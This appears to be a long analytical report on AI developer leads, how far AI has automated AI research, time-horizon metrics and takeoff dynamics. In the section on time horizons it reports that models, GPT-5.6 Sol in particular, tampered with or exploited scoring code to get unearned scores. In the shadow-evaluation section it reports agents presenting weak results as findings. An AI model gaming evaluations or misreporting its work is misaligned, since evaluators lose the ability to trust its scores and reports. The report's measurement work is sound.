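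That overstates it, because Epoch counted models rather than companies. On Epoch's later scores, one OpenAI model overtook another in eight of the 17 lead changes. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, and OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of the period. Google led twice, each time for about three weeks or less. The record fits a persistent leader with a narrow margin at least as well as it fits a contest with no lasting leader.

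Which model leads can depend on when Epoch calculated the scores. In its analysis of lead times, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on July 8, GPT-5.5 Pro still leads and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0. In the later table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point. Old scores shift because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds benchmarks and models. Its count also treats any increase as a new leader, even one well within the margin of error.

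The table below shows both gaps, calculated from Epoch's scores for the best released model from each of eight developers on August 2, 2026. The calculation converts points to time at 14 points a year and applies no tolerance to the horizontal gap.

| Developer | Best released model | ECI | Vertical gap (points) | Converted to months | Horizontal gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – | – |
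| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

Anthropic led OpenAI by less than one month on one measure and less than two months on the other, but the uncertainty in each score is equivalent to two or three months in either direction, so these figures can't show which company was ahead. The bottom four developers have identical horizontal gaps because their scores all fall between 153.1 and 155.1, and the frontier jumped from the lower score to the higher one on a single day in December 2025.

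Neither of two rankings from the autumn shows a company breaking away. GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI back in front on the ECI in September. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own index of economically useful tasks, placed OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second. The two indexes weigh different skills, so their rankings aren't directly comparable.

### The United States and China

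Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 is American. Using data to about December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. For each day, it measured how long ago the best American score had last been no more than one point above the best Chinese score. The 14-month maximum comes from the time a Chinese model took to pass GPT-4, which happened in May 2024.

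Applying the same rule to Epoch's August 2026 scores gives an average gap of about six months between late January and early August 2026. The gap ranged from 4.4 months, just after a strong Chinese release, to nearly eight months, just before one. Any single figure therefore depends partly on the date it was measured.

The four-month minimum is less reliable than the average. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and in the August 2026 scores R1 ranks above every American model available at its release except o1, which had come out 34 days earlier. By Epoch's rule, the gap was about five weeks. Presumably the earlier edition of the index put one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, from September 2024, above R1, and later data moved it below. If so, re-estimating the scores alone cut the smallest recorded gap by about three months.

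The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs the Chinese models itself rather than collecting published scores. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on nearly all of them, and its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks. In spring 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

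That sounds worse for China than Epoch's figures, mostly because CAISI measured one company, while Epoch's rule takes the best model in the country. On Epoch's scores, without the one-point tolerance, DeepSeek V4 Pro was also about eight and a half months behind when it came out in April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher and was about five months behind.

The remaining disagreement is about which tests to trust. Nearly all leading Chinese models up to 2025 were open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A plausible reason is that their developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, an index built mostly on published results would make the gap look too small. CAISI has the advantage of being able to use unpublished tests, but it is an agency of one of the two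 rivals, and outsiders can't check results on questions they haven't seen.

The table of developers also shows that the U.S. lead in August 2026 came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot and Alibaba were ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, so a serious setback at both leading companies would have removed most of the U.S. lead. A government that plans around a national lead should therefore track Anthropic and OpenAI separately, as well as the gap between countries.

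### Models the public can't test

The ECI leaves out most private models, since Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to score a model. The omission matters more if AI is speeding up AI research, because a company then has a reason to keep its best model for its own researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. It found that researchers often use new models before the public can. Its proposed indicators include the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released.

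Holding models back changes the real lead as follows:

real lead = public lead + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Release dates give the wrong gap between two developers only if the developers keep their models internal for different lengths of time. Suppose one company releases its models a month before its rival releases equivalents. If it uses each model internally for four months before release and the rival does so for one, its real lead is four months. The leader probably has the most to gain from secrecy.

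Toner and colleagues rate this indicator as among the easier to collect but not among the most valuable. They also describe signs from inside companies as trailing indicators of research automation, because companies adopt a capability only after it exists. For measuring a lead, however, the gap between internal use and public release changes earlier than any public sign. Companies could simply disclose when staff first had general use of each model, and outsiders could compare that date with the release date. But companies publish such information voluntarily and inconsistently, and details of how they use their own models may be valuable to competitors. A legal requirement might even reduce what governments learn informally, since company lawyers would then vet what staff share.

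Companies held back several important models in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, after partners in its Project Glasswing had been using it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch lists an early version without a score. Anthropic never released the successor to Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5, to the public, and according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* nobody could evaluate it independently. The same article describes a problem with the scores of Claude Fable 5, which was released. Safeguards blocked some requests, which evaluators could either retry on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count as failures. When Artificial Analysis tested the model, about 8 percent of tasks went to Opus 4.8. A published score for Claude Fable 5 may therefore reflect a mixture of two models, or one strong model penalized for refusing.

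OpenAI provided the clearest sign of a hidden frontier on October 6, 2026. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The manuscripts were good evidence that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than its public ones. Outsiders could examine the mathematics but not test the model on anything else. They couldn't measure the vertical gap because there was no common test, or the horizontal gap because OpenAI's rivals might have had unreleased models of their own.

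### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is an early but imprecise signpost. It changes months before benchmark scores do, because companies must buy chips, install them and find the electricity to run them before they can train a model. It is also harder to hide than a model, since data centers are large buildings with large power connections.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an imprecise guide to how well the model scores. Epoch puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute but scored about three points lower. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, so the true ratio may differ a good deal. By Epoch's later figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used roughly an eleventh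 of GPT-5's compute and came within two points of its score less than six months after GPT-5's release.

Followers can save compute by adopting methods the leader has already discovered. Two companies with equal total capacity may also have very different numbers of chips available for research, depending on how they divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Companies usually keep this split secret.

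Compute capacity may become a better predictor of capability as AI does more of the research. Toner and colleagues argue that a company with more chips could then run more copies of its automated researchers, or run them faster, so its compute advantage would turn more directly into a capability advantage. A rival with twice the chips is a moderate concern while people still do most of the thinking, but once AI does it, that rival has something like twice the research staff. Analysts should therefore give the compute gap more weight as measures of research automation rise. Sytsma's model suggests a similar effect for whole economies, where a hardware shortage can entrench the leader.

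### When a constant lead grows

The gap between two developers can stay the same in months while the leader's advantage grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, argued in his 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a rival only months behind could be far behind in capability if progress was fast enough. He was responding to the common view that in a soft (gradual) takeoff, rivals would always be close enough behind to prevent any one project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.

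Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, so the leader is 7 points ahead. The leader's progress then speeds up fourfold, to 56 points a year, and the follower's does the same six months later. In those six months the leader gains 28 points and the follower gains 7, so the vertical gap widens from 7 points to 28, about the distance from GPT-4o (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.3 Codex (released in February 2026). The horizontal gap stays at six months, so an analyst who tracked only months would miss that the leader's advantage had grown to two years of progress at the earlier rate.

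Kokotajlo withdrew his support for the post in a January 2021 review, writing that one of its key arguments was importantly flawed and recommending that it be left out of a collection of the year's best posts on the forum LessWrong. The arithmetic above is still correct, but it assumes that the lead stays constant in months, and there are reasons to expect otherwise. If the leader's methods leak or its models are available to imitate, followers can copy faster and the lead shrinks. If the leader's own AI does the research and stays private, the follower doesn't get the same acceleration six months later, and the lead may grow.

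Recent data provide a modest test of this assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. If faster progress made it easier for followers to catch up, China's gap in months should have narrowed sharply. It averaged seven months up to late 2025 and about six in the first seven months of 2026, so the assumption held up fairly well. But reasoning models were a large part of that acceleration, and other companies could build them once OpenAI had shown that they worked. An acceleration that came from private AI researchers, the case that worried Kokotajlo, would be harder to copy, so the test is only weak evidence about that case.

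### Warning time and false alarms

Public scores would give late warning of a runaway leader. Suppose two companies are level, and one starts improving at 28 points a year while the other continues at 14. A gap of five points, roughly the smallest that stands out from the noise, opens in about four months. If the faster company also withholds each model for three months, outsiders see the gap after about seven months. If it improves at 56 points a year instead, the gap opens in only six weeks, but outsiders still see it only after four and a half months. Secrecy therefore accounts for more of the delay in a faster takeoff, and a government would gain more from knowing about internal models.

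False alarms are also common. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it led the best rival model by 7.5 points, or more than six months of progress at the trend rate. A trigger set at seven points would have fired. DeepSeek's R1 cut the gap to three points within five weeks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025. o1's lead came from a new method that others could reproduce. A vertical gap would be more convincing if it stayed wide through two or three rounds of rival releases, but waiting for those releases would delay detection by several months at recent rates.

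Small public gaps can also give false reassurance, since they are likely whether the race is close or the leader is keeping its best models private. They are weak evidence of which is true unless analysts also know how long developers hold models before release. A company may need to know whether the race is close for its own decisions. Anthropic's safety policy now makes a pause in development depend partly on whether it has a significant lead, and in August 2026 its public lead over OpenAI was less than one point.

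## How much AI research AI now does

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how much of the leader's research AI already does. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic, and at OpenAI it completed without help nearly half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. It was still poor at judging which results were worth pursuing and whether it had achieved them. These facts don't show how much automation speeds up AI progress, because a company could automate nearly all of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to run.

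### From engineering to strategy

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch training runs for crashes, fix bugs and build data sets. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. AI has taken over more of the engineers' work than of the scientists'. One company employee who attended the 2025 workshop was using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

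The workshop report describes a ladder of automation that rises from engineering through experiments and ideation (thinking of what to try) to strategy (setting the direction of a whole research program). The ladder suggests the order in which to expect signs of automation, but data about its top rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation. Until an AI can produce worthwhile ideas, researchers can learn little about how well it would run a research program, and by the time it can run one, people have little left to do. A government that waited for evidence of AI-led strategy might have almost no warning.

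Evidence from the bottom rungs comes sooner but is less decisive. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very high automation or a plateau much earlier. Someone who expects a plateau can accept that AI codes superbly and still doubt that it will ever choose good research questions, so a high coding score is about equally likely under both views. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because each side interprets the data through its own assumptions about how AI research works.

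They still recommend collecting several types of indicator: broad measures of capability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. Outsiders can run the capability tests and benchmarks on any released model, but companies hold nearly all the data about what happens inside them.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, has grown from seconds to at least a working day in about four years.

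| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

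The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 edition of the test suite. In March, METR corrected a modeling assumption, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. In its original 2025 study, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

The longest time horizons in the table are much less certain than the shortest. The January suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a skilled person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so its upper limit was unclear. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". At a doubling every four months, the two ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart. METR considers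 any value above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. It also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models because of limited capacity.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR reported in 2025 that models were increasingly exploiting bugs in its scoring code, or tampering with the setup, to get high scores without solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, did this so often that its horizon depends mainly on how METR scores those attempts. Counting them as failures gives the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives the highest, over 270 hours. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while the highest gives credit for work it didn't do. The gap between them equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.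 A government that had set a trigger at 40 hours, a working week, would have had to decide how to score the cheating before it knew whether the trigger had fired.

Even reliable horizons can mislead, because equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the rapid growth in those years reflects the tasks rather than the models. Growth since then is better evidence of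 progress, because difficulty rises more steeply above 30 minutes.

In July 2026 METR introduced another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person would get the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further one percent improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

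METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly tuned record. It checked the gains for noise and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped training up by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but many weren't very original. A dollar scale avoids the pass-or-fail problem and includes the cost of computing, which task length leaves out. However, the human figure is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model, and METR calls it very uncertain.

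*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026, covers work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

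The evaluation-design result matters most here because Toner and colleagues list designing evaluations among the scientist's tasks. But it covers only one kind of task, graded by people who do that task for a living, so it can't establish how well AI does at research judgment in general. An obvious explanation for the result is that companies improve models by having them practice on tasks a program can grade, and no program can quickly grade the choice of a research direction. If a company found a way around that, scores on such tasks could rise fast, and a score of zero doesn't show how close any company is to finding one.

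### What companies count

Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The share can rise without AI replacing anyone. If a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and then has AI add 400 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI's share is 80 percent, though people write as much as before. AI code that is wordier than a person's also inflates the figure. Because the figure counts lines, even a share near 100 percent would not show who decided what the code should do.

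Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more direct measure because it estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The index rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Its weak point is that Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, which would inflate the index if those models credit AI too generously. The index would also rise if staff shifted toward projects that suit AI, even if Claude were no better at other projects.

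Benjamin Todd, one of several people to extrapolate from these data, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his projection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The index has only two published points, so any extrapolation is imprecise. If it keeps gaining about four percentage points a month, it reaches 90 percent in late 2027, close to Todd's date for near-full automation. If it follows the S-curve typical of new technologies, starting from 1 percent in February, it reaches 90 percent around the beginning of 2027. If the remaining work is the judgment-heavy kind that METR tested, it may level off well below 90 percent.

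OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds OpenAI's rates for communication (69 percent), analysis (58 percent) and building research infrastructure (43 percent). Infrastructure is engineering, the bottom rung of the ladder, yet agents succeed at it less often than at analysis, so AI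 isn't climbing the ladder one rung at a time.

An agent's measured success rate depends heavily on which tasks count as successes. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A company that counted every success would report a rate more than twice as high as one that counted only unaided work. Rates also rise if researchers hand over only tasks they expect agents to manage, and fall if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work. TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, so a rate based on a quick look would be too high.

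OpenAI's success rates also allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. Assuming that the two groups of tasks are three and six hours long, and that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles, the October rates give a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, up from just under one hour in March. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's rate. But METR's most cautious figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, about five times as long as the October horizon.

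The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at 80 percent success, where horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He concludes that those extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do in real work. This is a strong point about the present level of automation, since researchers can hand over work unchecked only if AI nearly always succeeds at it. It is weaker as a forecast, because the 50 percent horizon is growing quickly by OpenAI's own figures, and real tasks may get easier for AI as companies reorganize their work around it.

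OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October, at the prices it charges outside customers, or about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. In a survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. The dollar figures measure an input and rise with wasteful use as well as useful work. The survey asked about a hypothetical trade, so it shows enthusiasm better than it shows how much work agents do.

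Staff from METR, an outside group, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, with access to internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that people still controlled the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work under supervision, but it suggests that "leads" does not mean "does alone".

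Outsiders can only partly check this account. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its overall conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's access to such evidence depends on the policy of the company it is examining. A company could therefore withdraw access just when the findings became alarming.

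### Open-ended research questions

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a score that a program checks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried something closer to a researcher's job. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't online yet, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

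The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and open web access to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers failed. The authors gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and were confident or certain of their verdicts.

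The agents failed even though they understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. They tested their ideas on small data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach after that, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats.

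This complicates the ladder, which places ideation above experiments. At least in these two cases, the agents were reasonable at proposing ideas but bad at judging what evidence would settle them, which is part of designing an experiment. Good research ideas from AI therefore don't show that it has mastered the lower rungs.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and they have released what material they can so that other experts can judge. They also repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This doesn't contradict METR's figures for that model, because even 270 hours is less than seven working weeks, and the original authors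 had spent months. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result applies to mid-2026.

Peer review is an alternative check, but an acceptance is weak evidence unless the developer says how many papers it submitted. One of three manuscripts by the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance.

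### Metrics that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes 14 metrics to fill the gaps. They are intended to cover the extent of automation, the rate of AI progress and how well people can still oversee the research. The table shows the nine that concern the extent of automation.

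| Metric | Who could collect it | Leading or trailing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Companies; outside testers for released models | Leading | Favors work that a program can mark |
| Randomized trials comparing people and AI | Companies, with much effort | Leading | Slow, so results may describe an outdated model |
| Staff surveys of productivity | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design | Trailing | Answers cost nothing and are hard to check |
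| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies; governments through confidential reports | Trailing | Hard to separate deciding from advising |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with time-tracking software | Trailing | Staff may resent it or log it carelessly |
| Number of researchers | Companies; outsiders from public sources | Trailing | Hiring can grow while AI takes over work |
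| How computing power is divided | Companies; governments in confidence; outsiders roughly | Trailing | Reveals the size of AI's share of the work but not who directs it |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people | Companies; governments in confidence | Trailing | Chip prices and salaries also change it |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Companies | Trailing | Permission isn't use |

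Chan and colleagues call capability tests leading indicators. The other metrics lag behind what AI can do, but they could still change well before the effects are visible outside the company, and they are harder to inflate by training a model on the test.

Staff surveys are probably the least useful measure on their own. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Spending and computing shares come from accounts and machine logs rather than people's estimates. OpenAI's figures for daily agent use already give a partial measure of the capital share, but a full measure would also need salaries and the cost of experiments.

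Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would ease companies' fear of helping competitors, but they would also hide the most important case, in which one company automates its research while the others don't. That company's change would barely move an average over five firms. A government worried about one company pulling far ahead needs figures for each company, even if it never publishes them. OpenAI has called for a legal duty on AI companies to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. This would be a stronger measure than confidential totals if it required comparable definitions.

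### How much notice the readings give

If Todd's projection is right and near-full automation comes at the end of 2027, a measure that takes three months to agree on and nine months to take effect must begin by the end of 2026. Anthropic published its index in September 2026, which left about three months' warning. If the index instead follows the S-curve and passes 90 percent around the beginning of 2027, the same measure should have begun around the beginning of 2026, before the index had registered anything. The index therefore gives enough warning for a measure this slow only if automation is gradual.

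Early evidence is also weaker than late evidence. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of near-full automation within two years at 30 percent. If a strong engineering score would appear in 95 percent of the worlds where that happens and 80 percent of those where it doesn't, seeing one raises the estimate only to 34 percent. If an agent would soon pass a shadow evaluation in 60 percent of the worlds heading for automation and 10 percent of the others, a pass would raise the estimate to 72 percent, but it might come only months before automation. A failure like the ones in 2026 would lower the estimate to 16 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, and 16 percent would be too low if companies have much better models in private.

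Two changes would make the stronger test give earlier warning. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and newer models. Reporting graded scores each time, rather than only pass or fail, could show agents moving from 1 out of 6 toward acceptance. Companies could also let outsiders run the same test on their best internal models. That would add a few months of warning, roughly the time a company keeps a model to itself, and the graders would need to see only the finished papers.

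## Whether AI is speeding up AI progress

Automating research affects takeoff speed only if it makes AI improve faster, and much of the gain can be lost before that happens. A researcher may finish some tasks ten times as fast with AI, but her company gets less than ten times as much done because people still do some of the work at the old speed. The pace at which the company's models improve rises by even less, because it also depends on computing power, which faster researchers can't create. Analysts therefore have to measure uplift (how many times more a researcher or company gets done with AI than without it) separately at each stage.

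### From faster tasks to faster progress

The loss inside a company follows Amdahl's law, a rule that computer designers use to work out how much a machine gains when they speed up one part of it. If p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did its 80 percent instantly, the project would take 20 days, a speed-up of five times. Making 90 percent of the work ten times faster would help slightly more, cutting the project to 19 days.

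AI's work may also need repair. METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. If a person had to redo half of AI's share in the example, taking half the original time, the repairs would add 20 days and reduce the total speed-up to 2.1.

Faster research may speed up AI progress by much less. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods, known as software progress. Extra research work speeds up only software progress, and probably less than proportionally, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Suppose that with a fixed number of chips, software progress rises with the square root of the work done. A 3.6-fold speed-up in the work would then make software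 progress 1.9 times as fast. If software accounted for half of earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. The square root and the half are illustrative, but they show how a tenfold gain on most research tasks could barely change a model's scores.

The uplift that Anthropic's staff report also appears to overstate how much AI is speeding up progress. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users on its staff reported a median uplift of twofold and a mean above threefold, according to the LessWrong user wunan. METR's Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated. In October 2026, staff reported a twelvefold uplift, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR estimated only about a twofold speedup in the improvement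 of the company's models.

Some of that difference comes from people changing what they work on. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a day on experiments that AI can't help with. She now spends four hours on experiments and four making charts, which AI lets her do ten times as fast. Her uplift on her old tasks is 1, meaning no gain. The charts would have taken 40 hours by hand, so she now does 44 hours of work in eight, and her uplift on her current tasks is 5.5. If the charts are worth as much to the company as five hours of experiments, her uplift in value is 9/8, or about 1.1. She could honestly give any of these three numbers in a survey.

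METR (2026) tried to separate value from speed in a survey of 349 technical workers. The median worker reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that estimate.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, inferred uplift from output. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift of more than two for individual researchers, though he noted that others at METR disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed the same ratio of coding to other work, then even if coding took no time they could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that either code can partly replace the other work or much of the extra code adds little. One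 reader gave Kwa an example of extra code adding little, saying that easier coding allowed more tests of product ideas but turned up good ones about as often as before.

### Randomized trials

METR's 2025 developer trial is the best evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The trial tested early-2025 tools on familiar code, so the slowdown is poor evidence about speedups from AI in late 2026. The misjudgment is more worrying, because staff surveys depend on the same kind of self-assessment.

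METR began a second study with newer AI tools, but in February 2026 it announced that it had to change the design. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and they withheld the tasks on which they would miss it most. METR's raw estimates were that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers from the first trial and 4 percent for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, since the estimates leave out the withheld tasks. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

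A pilot that METR published on November 30, 2026, avoids the problem by giving every participant an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which adapts a trained model to a new purpose. Participants have no reason to refuse and cannot switch to a task that suits AI better. The method measures the newer model's advantage over the older one rather than over working unaided. Repeating it with each generation of models could still show whether uplift was growing.

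### When acceleration sustains itself

Faster progress becomes a fast takeoff if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe this condition in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organization. Chan and colleagues cite their paper when describing a loop in which AI writes better software for AI, and the improved AI then writes still better software.

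Let r be the number of times that software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on those chips. Then

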